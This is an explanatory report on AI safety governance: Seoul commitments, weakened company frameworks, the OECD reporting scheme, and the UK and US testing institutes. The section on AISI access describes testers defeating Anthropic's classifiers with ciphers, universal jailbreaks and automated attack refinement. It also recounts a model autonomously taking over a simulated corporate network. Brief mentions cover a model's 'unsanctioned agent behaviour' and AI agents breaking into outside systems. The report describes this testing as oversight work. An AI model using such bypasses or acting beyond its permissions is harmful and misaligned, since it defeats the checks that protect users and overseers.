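The most prominent accusation that a company broke its Seoul promises concerns Google. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no safety results at the time. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on April 3 that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But Google had already offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, according to TIME. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the UK or US institute had tested it, Google did not answer.

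On April 16, three weeks and a day after the release, Google published a short model card with little on safety and nothing on external testing. On April 28 it added a 17-page document with specific evaluations, in which it concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned external testers but did not name them.

On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its commitments in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published. The signatories came from several parties and included the former defence secretary Lord Browne. (PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63.) The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name the government bodies and other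 outsiders that test each model (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025).

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", some of them by the UK institute. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers. But it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

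Whether Google broke its commitments depends on which one is in question. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* cites two paragraphs. One is the promise to assess risks before deployment, and even PauseAI claims only that Google violated its "spirit". That is about right, because Google says it tested the model before release, and the commitments require companies to consider external results only "as appropriate" and set no deadline for publishing anything.

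In the other paragraph, companies promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in risk assessment. PauseAI has a better case here. Google could perhaps have met this promise with a general description of its practices, since the text does not clearly require an explanation for every model. But Google declined to say whether a government had tested its leading model, then took almost five months to answer, which was hardly transparent. The text gives no one the authority to rule on the complaint, so the dispute ended with only the two sides' statements.

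Like Google, OpenAI has released a product before publishing its safety report. Its Deep Research tool came out in February 2025 and the report followed 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first model card. OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition of frontier AI partly supports that argument. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had singled out Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

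### How companies rewrote their frameworks

The companies reserved the right to revise their approach as the science developed, so a change is not in itself a breach. A change should be judged by whether the company explained it and kept its Seoul promises in the new version.

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to external red-teaming of its safeguards. In the August version, it says only that it "may" give outside red teams access to unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify".

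Google DeepMind's changes were more mixed. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers more risks, including manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). It also covers models that the company uses only internally. But several commitments became vaguer:

- The threshold for AI that accelerates AI research had included an example, a doubling of the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates".
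- The company's safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- The old version named three internal councils with a role in oversight. The new one refers to an "appropriate governance function".
- Google DeepMind may now take into account how much risk its model adds to what competitors have already released.

Neither company published a clear justification for weakening these passages, so it is hard to tell whether they had found the old wording impractical or simply wanted more freedom.

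OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors when it updated its Preparedness Framework. An early version included a programme for finding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such process in the version they scored. OpenAI still commits to halting development at its highest capability threshold until it has suitable safeguards, but its leadership makes the final decision and can make it without the company's internal safety advisory group.

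Anthropic, which had published the first framework of this kind, made the largest retreat. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed this unilateral pledge. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

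Anthropic mainly argued that one company stopping would not make the world safer if less careful competitors kept going, since they would then set the pace. The old policy already contained a milder form of this reasoning. Under that policy, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small".

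The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's retreat, which one wrote had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended restoring the pledge. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade, partly for its detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the pledge. A promise to pause is most valuable when competitors are close behind, because that is when pausing puts a company at the greatest disadvantage. The new condition removes the promise in those circumstances.

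It also fits poorly with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for what competitors are doing. Anthropic could reply that companies choose their own thresholds, and that a risk can be tolerable if others have already created it. The text probably allows this, since it lets companies define thresholds using any "relevant risk factors". Anthropic did better on procedure than xAI or Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues note that it published extensive reasons for the change, as the Seoul text requires. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic then revised the policy three more times in April and May, reaching version 3.4.

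If companies measure their risks against one another, their standards can fall together. Suppose one developer releases a model that helps with cyberattacks and has weak safeguards. A second developer can then reason that its own model adds little danger and relax its safeguards too, and a third can cite both as precedents. Each step may look small, but the total risk grows. But the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable, and a single company can't resolve them by rewriting its own policy.

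By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other leading developers, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, although in Seoul each company had promised to stop on its own.

### The Paris and India summits

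The companies' frameworks lacked common thresholds. At the end of the Seoul summit, countries said they would develop proposals for such thresholds with companies and researchers, for discussion before the Paris summit, according to the UK government. The Paris declaration of February 2025 set no such thresholds, and the UK and the United States declined to sign it.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated, anonymous information about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. The usage information could help governments study the effects of AI on jobs, and the testing could reveal models that work badly outside English. Neither commitment added to the Seoul promise about when to stop developing or deploying a model. Anthropic weakened its own version of that promise in the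 same month.

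## The G7 reporting scheme and the international network of institutes

The companies that signed in Seoul promised to be open about their work, but each chose its own way of reporting. The G7 has tried to get companies to answer the same questions. In 2023, after its summit in Hiroshima, Japan, it adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from the AI policy non-profit CAIDP, lists the code's 11 actions, which include identifying risks, securing systems, labelling AI-generated content and reporting publicly. The actions therefore overlap heavily with the White House commitments.

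In March 2024 G7 ministers agreed to find a way to monitor whether companies used the code. They gave the job to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which launched a reporting form in February 2025.

### The form and its checks

The first version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections on risk evaluation, security, public documentation, governance, content labelling, safety research and the benefits of AI to society. Most of the questions are open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers. One is specifically about whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats, which the White House signatories had rarely documented in public. OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the whole form takes three to four hours.

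Companies confirm that their answers are truthful, and the OECD publishes them in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

The OECD lists participants on its website and can remove any that give false information, act inconsistently with their reports or go more than a year without filing. However, the OECD does not look for false answers, so someone else would have to find them.

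### Who filed

The OECD published 19 reports in May 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 24 that had arrived by late November. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. One report, from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, was four pages longer than Anthropic's.

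OECD staff wrote at the time that eight companies had helped develop the form and committed to the first round: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and Salesforce. All eight filed, though Amazon was six months late. Meta and xAI have never filed. Alibaba and DeepSeek probably could not file, because the scheme is open only to organisations from OECD countries and other countries that have joined the OECD's work on AI, and China is not one of them.

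A simpler version of the form, 2.0, came out in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to OECD (2026). By late November the OECD had published 35 reports from that year. Ten were from France, which held the G7 presidency and had produced none in 2025. Sixteen of the 25 first-round participants had filed again, counting an entry that appears to be Google's. Cohere was the only prominent model developer among the 19 newcomers. Many of the others mainly use AI or build products with it, such as RATP, the Paris public transport operator.

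| Company | Pages in 2025 report | Filed in 2026 (by late November) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 30 | Yes |
| Google | 28 | Apparently |
| Amazon | 23 | No, though it had pledged to |
| Anthropic | 10 | Yes |
| Cohere | No report | Yes |
| Mistral | No report | No, though it had pledged to |
| Meta, xAI | No report | No |

The page counts come from Bogen and colleagues.

Only about 20 of the roughly 55 organisations on the list of pledges had a 2026 report by late November, six months after they promised to fill in a form that takes an afternoon. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the others may just be late, but they missed the September 1 cutoff for its next analysis.

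### Two answers to the same question

One question is about how a company tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it in five paragraphs. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names the UK and US institutes, METR and Apollo Research as outside testers.

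In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer is a single sentence referring readers to a section of the company's website. Anthropic answered most of the form this way, including a five-part question on security.

OpenAI's answer covers who tested a model and roughly how much effort the testing took, but not what the testers found or whether any of this delayed the launch. The GPT-4o example was almost a year old and came from a system card OpenAI had already published. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI explains that models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before release, so readers can work out part of its decision process.

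Readers of Anthropic's report have to follow its links for any substantive information. The linked pages may well contain more than OpenAI's five paragraphs, but Anthropic can change them after filing, and it has. In an archived copy, Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its internal guidebook and a model for the industry. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* presented the policy as a voluntary supplement to a separate framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The April 2025 report still refers readers to the policy in the same words, although Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic has, however, kept the old copy online, so readers can compare the two versions.

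### What the first round showed

The OECD's own study of 20 reports found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole (OECD, 2025). Nobody had verified the reports, however, so the study can only show that larger firms, which have more people to write reports, described more advanced practices.

Bogen and colleagues were more sceptical. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models, and ten mixed the two, which makes the reports hard to compare. About a third relied heavily on links. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. The organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked. The researchers also noted the paradox that well-resourced companies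 under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, and instead directed readers to documents they had already published.

The form's wording caused some of this, because many questions are essentially about whether a company does something. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "yes" to a question about whether they used incident reports to identify risks, and neither had to elaborate.

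Bogen and colleagues nonetheless think completing the form is useful to the companies themselves, since it can reveal gaps in their policies and make departments agree on who is responsible for what. That is plausible, particularly for a small company that has never written its policies down. The process is less likely to have changed much at Anthropic, which mostly linked to existing pages.

The reports have had few readers so far. In a survey by Bogen and colleagues, which drew 110 responses from people who work on AI, about half of the respondents had heard of the scheme but did not know it in detail. Participants in the scheme may not want their reports compared more closely. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of them and met with objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

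### Does a common form help?

Supporters of common reporting expect it to save companies work and make companies easier to compare. The savings are doubtful so far. The OECD warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, so companies must still meet any duties under California or EU law separately. Some companies also told Bogen and colleagues that the first form's flexibility meant they spent more time working out what to include.

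The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* should make reports easier to compare, because it replaces many open questions with tick-boxes and marks which questions are for model developers, application developers and users of AI. Some of the questions are also better. Companies have to explain how they set thresholds for severe risks, with the Seoul commitments given as an example. They also have to say who can approve a release and what evidence that person needs, which the White House promises on red-teaming had left out.

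But ticks are easy to compare partly because they omit so much detail. A company can tick "internal red teaming" whether its staff spent an afternoon or three months attacking a model. A few boxes are not really safeguards. For example, under measures to promote lawful use of data, a company can tick that its training makes "non-consumptive use" of the material, which reads more like a copyright defence.

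Critics object that unverified self-reports reward good writing. That was largely true of the first round, although Anthropic met the requirements with only ten pages. The form is much more useful for learning specific facts, such as who can stop a release, than for judging how good a company's testing is. A company that lies about such facts risks being contradicted by its own staff.

### An independent measure of disclosure

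Outside researchers can at least withhold credit for vague answers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by a team at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. One indicator is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labelling.

In the first edition, from October 2023, ten developers scored between 12 and 54 out of 100, with an average of 37, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* applied the same indicators to 14 developers about six months later, and the average rose to 58. The different mix of companies explains little of this rise, because the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, although OpenAI gained only one. A change in method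 may explain more, because the researchers searched for information themselves in 2023 but asked developers to supply it in 2024, and developers are better at finding their own disclosures.

The average then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies were least open about their training data and the computing power they used for training. Meta, which has never filed with the OECD, dropped from 60 to 31.

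It is hard to say how much of the fall was real. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney. Adding companies cannot explain the drop in Meta's own score, but the harder indicators could explain some of it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the change in criteria but still concludes that individual companies had become much less transparent. That is probably right for Meta, given the size of its drop. To know how far transparency fell across the industry, the researchers would have to score the 2025 disclosures against the old indicators.

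The index can also give different scores to answers that look alike. One indicator covers how a developer acquires its training data. OpenAI disclosed that it used public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives it zero. Anthropic listed similar sources but added that it runs its own web crawler, which follows websites' instructions on what it may collect. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives it the point, presumably because Anthropic described a method as well as its sources. Anthropic disclosed more on this indicator even though its OECD report was much shorter, so the length of a filing is a poor guide to openness.

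Like Wang and colleagues' scores, the index measures only what companies disclose, so a developer could earn a point by describing a procedure it does not follow.

### The international network of institutes

Checking a company's claims about a model requires testing the model. Several governments have set up institutes to do this, and in November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

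The network has mostly worked on testing methods. In its first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to make things up when summarising a text. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results, so governments should be careful about comparing one country's test of one model with another country's test of a different model.

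A second exercise tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, so a company that tests them only in English could honestly report good results and still release a model that gives dangerous help in other languages. The institutes also still needed people to check the AI systems they used to grade answers. A third exercise, in 2025, extended this work to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

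These exercises required little from the companies. Llama 3.1 and both models in the language tests had weights that anyone could download, so the institutes could run them without the developers' help. The network has no legal power to demand access to an unreleased model, and any access depends on what an individual member has negotiated or what its national law requires. The network also has no authority to punish a company or delay a release.

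In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK and US institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names that year. The new name describes the joint exercises quite accurately, since they had always focused more on the science of testing than on deciding whether a particular model was safe.

The OECD's new form links companies' reports to this network, though only slightly. Companies that use independent red-teamers must say whether any of the network's institutes were involved. They do not have to name the institute, the model or the result, but an institute would know whether it had taken part, so this is one of the few answers on the form that governments could check against their own records.

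## The UK institute: testing by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government body that regularly tests powerful AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It has no legal right to access models before release, so each developer decides whether to let it test them.

The arrangement dates from 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three AI companies and raised the risks of AI, according to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*. He got each of them to agree to give a task force of British officials access to its latest models before release. In June he announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would provide early access, as Morrison reported in the New Statesman. The government gave the task force, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, an initial £100 million.

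### The Bletchley summit

Sunak then hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. One of the organisers told a House of Commons committee that they chose the date because the technology was at a turning point. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and they expected developers to spend 10 to 100 times as much on 2024 models. Before the summit, the government outlined nine areas of safety policy, including red-teaming, the security of model weights and the reporting of vulnerabilities. Companies replied with descriptions of what they were doing in each area. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) is one of these replies.

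At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intended it. They also said that the developers of these models had a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them. The declaration imposed no duties on any company.

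In a separate announcement on the second day, Sunak said that like-minded governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He said Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had agreed to deepen the access they already gave the taskforce, which now became the AI Safety Institute. But there appears to be no public document in which any of these companies promised to hand over a particular kind of model by a particular time.

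### The dispute over early access

By February 2024 the institute had started pre-deployment testing, according to a progress report summarised in Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). The Financial Times reported that companies were already asking how long the tests would take and what would happen if testers found a risk. China Daily relayed a government spokesperson's reply that the institute would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and would expect them to deal with any risks before launch. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release.

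In April, press reports claimed that most leading developers had still not given the institute early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every country.

The House of Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models, and it asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. The committee considered a refusal a breach of the Bletchley agreement, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*.

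AISI gave a more favourable account in May 2024, describing "real engagement" from the leading companies and saying it had tested a frontier model before deployment. But its first published results came from models that were already public, and it did not name them. It found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) could defeat their safeguards.

*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institute had tested 16 models by November, and that officials said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". The total doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how many of the 16 models the institute had access to before release.

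The committee's accusation of a breach is hard to prove. A company could reply that it had agreed to cooperate on testing in general but had never promised the UK access to every model. The questions about timing were also fair, since a six-week test is a serious problem for a company that plans to launch in four weeks. But Sunak named the companies when he announced the agreement, and none of them seems to have corrected him in public, so they got credit for a stronger promise than some of them were willing to keep.

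### A new name and a narrower remit

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

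The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, and would also work with defence and cyber security agencies. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority, and that it was unclear whether the government had any other plan for dealing with them.

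Kyle claimed that the institute's work "won't change" (TechRadar, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*), although his own department's press release called the announcement a "reset" (DSIT, 2025). He was mostly right about the testing of dangerous capabilities. In a written statement ten days later, the government said that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The institute also kept its research on whether people might lose control of an AI system, which a body that dealt only with criminals and hostile states could have dropped.

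The institute is sizeable despite its narrower remit. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical staff. Its US counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which implies a UK budget of around $80 million. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

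### What the companies hand over

The companies and the institute have not published the detailed terms of their testing agreements, so outsiders have to infer them from each side's descriptions. The fullest descriptions date from September 2025. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the work began as consultations and grew into a continuing partnership, in which British and American government testers had access to its systems at various stages of development.

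The testers get much more access than ordinary users. Anthropic gave them non-public versions of its systems, internal security information and data from its classifiers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A classifier is a separate program that scans conversations with a model and blocks dangerous ones. OpenAI provided "helpful-only" models, which it had not trained to refuse requests, and the reasoning of its automated safety monitor. With a helpful-only model, testers can find out what a model can do without first defeating its safeguards, which they can then test separately.

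Access of this kind has changed products. According to company disclosures summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, British and American testers attacked several versions of the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One weakness involved ciphers. For example, a tester might write a forbidden question in a code that the classifier fails to recognise but the model can decode and answer. The testers also found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and ways to refine an attack automatically until it succeeded. In response, Anthropic changed the architecture of its safeguards and improved particular filters. The institute also repeatedly attacked the biological safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

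These accounts come from the companies, which like to be seen cooperating, and AISI, which welcomed them, is not a neutral judge of its own usefulness. Still, the companies described specific flaws in their own products, which firms rarely do just for publicity. They also probably would not have given a government team this much access without an agreement, so the institute has a better claim than most voluntary schemes to have led to something that would not have happened otherwise. It is less clear how much the institute added to the companies' own red-teaming, because their staff might have found some of the same flaws later.

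All of these examples concern improvements to safeguards. There is no well-documented case of the institute's findings causing a company to delay or cancel a release, and the institute has no power to order either.

### Who decides what to publish

The institute publishes some results under its own name, but it isn't clear whether a company can veto or edit them. It also does not appear to say how many tests it has kept private. The public learned that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only because Google eventually said so.

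Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed description of a working jailbreak would help attackers, and companies would be less willing to share unfinished models if every flaw became public. But a tester that depends on invitations also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that invite it. The institute did publish an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, but without a list of what it has tested, outsiders cannot tell whether its published results are typical.

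### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The institute's best-known results concern hacking. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In cyber ranges, it attacks a simulated computer network and must complete a long series of steps, each dependent on earlier ones.

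Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. In 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, a test range that simulates a corporate network, it completed all 32 steps and took over the whole network. No model had done this before, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. But the range had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result applies to poorly protected networks.

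A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance in more than a third of such comparisons if the two versions were equally capable. Solving Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

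The institute also estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The change raises the implied growth over a year from roughly threefold to roughly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, although the institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

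Ministers used this work almost immediately. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, an April 15 letter about Mythos, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned companies that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. Quinn reported that they cited the institute's testing as evidence that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. That rate is somewhat faster than the institute's February estimate and implies eightfold growth in a year.

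The tests probably had less influence on the release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access, and the institute published its results afterwards. The institute may have shared them with Anthropic earlier, but neither organisation has publicly said that the results led to the decision to restrict the model. The tests mainly benefited the government and the businesses it warned, which got an assessment of the model from someone other than its developer.

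### When the invitation did not come

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a few organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That month the US government temporarily barred foreign nationals from using the two models.

On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access to it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although it had given similar US organisations access. OpenAI, by contrast, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

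Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the request of the US government, but nobody confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. It had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report.

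Later in September the problem seemed to spread. The White House had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute could still examine such models after their release, but that would be too late to fix a flaw before anyone could exploit it.

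On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He had lobbied for the US to change its position, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping bring ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

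The earlier disputes were about whether companies would keep their word. In September the UK's problem was instead that a company might be willing to share a model but unable to if its own government objected. A British law requiring access might not have helped much. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in the UK, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations, so it had no British sales of the model to lose.

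### The missing law

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation to underpin the institute's powers. Officials told Hersey that November that the legislation would make it easier to work with more companies. By April 2026 the government's emphasis had changed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer, Narayan (2026) wrote that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and described the institute's role as building evidence to inform the government. A medical regulator, for instance, would then deal with a hospital's use of an AI tool, while the company that trained the underlying model would have no general duty to let anyone test it.

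Pressure for a law grew after AI agents broke into outside systems over the summer. In a letter on September 4, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough. The government's AI update three days later listed no frontier AI bill. On September 14 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

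So far, the government has responded by looking at an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers will explore strengthening it against AI risks, including the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight. They will also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses.

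Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that this came with "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of those incidents. Her criticism is fair, because a hospital can report that an AI agent broke into its records but can't report a near miss inside a developer's laboratory.

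Some members of the House of Lords wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute to the bill, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The government opposed a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The UK now has the opposite problem in AI. The institute has a hundred or more experts, but it lacks the power the factory inspectors had to enter without the owner's permission, and needs a company's consent to examine an unreleased model.

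A statute could also clarify the institute's duties to Parliament. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee received no definite reply until September, when the institute offered a date on which Parliament would not be sitting. The committee's chair complained that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

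The institute does have the prime minister's attention. At the end of November, its directors warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

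Burnham quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee on November 30. He proposed an international agreement under the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, based on principles that include human control and independent verification of how companies develop AI. G20 leaders would sign it in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

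## The US institute: from safety institute to standards centre

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the UK, under President Biden's executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute's job was to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and bring outside organisations together in a consortium. Like its British counterpart, it had no power to make a company hand over a model.

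Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in early 2024 and left a year later. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reports that she oversaw its first agreements to test companies' models before release. By the time she left, President Trump had revoked Biden's order. The institute survived the revocation, but Congress had never passed a law to establish it, so the new administration could reshape or close it.

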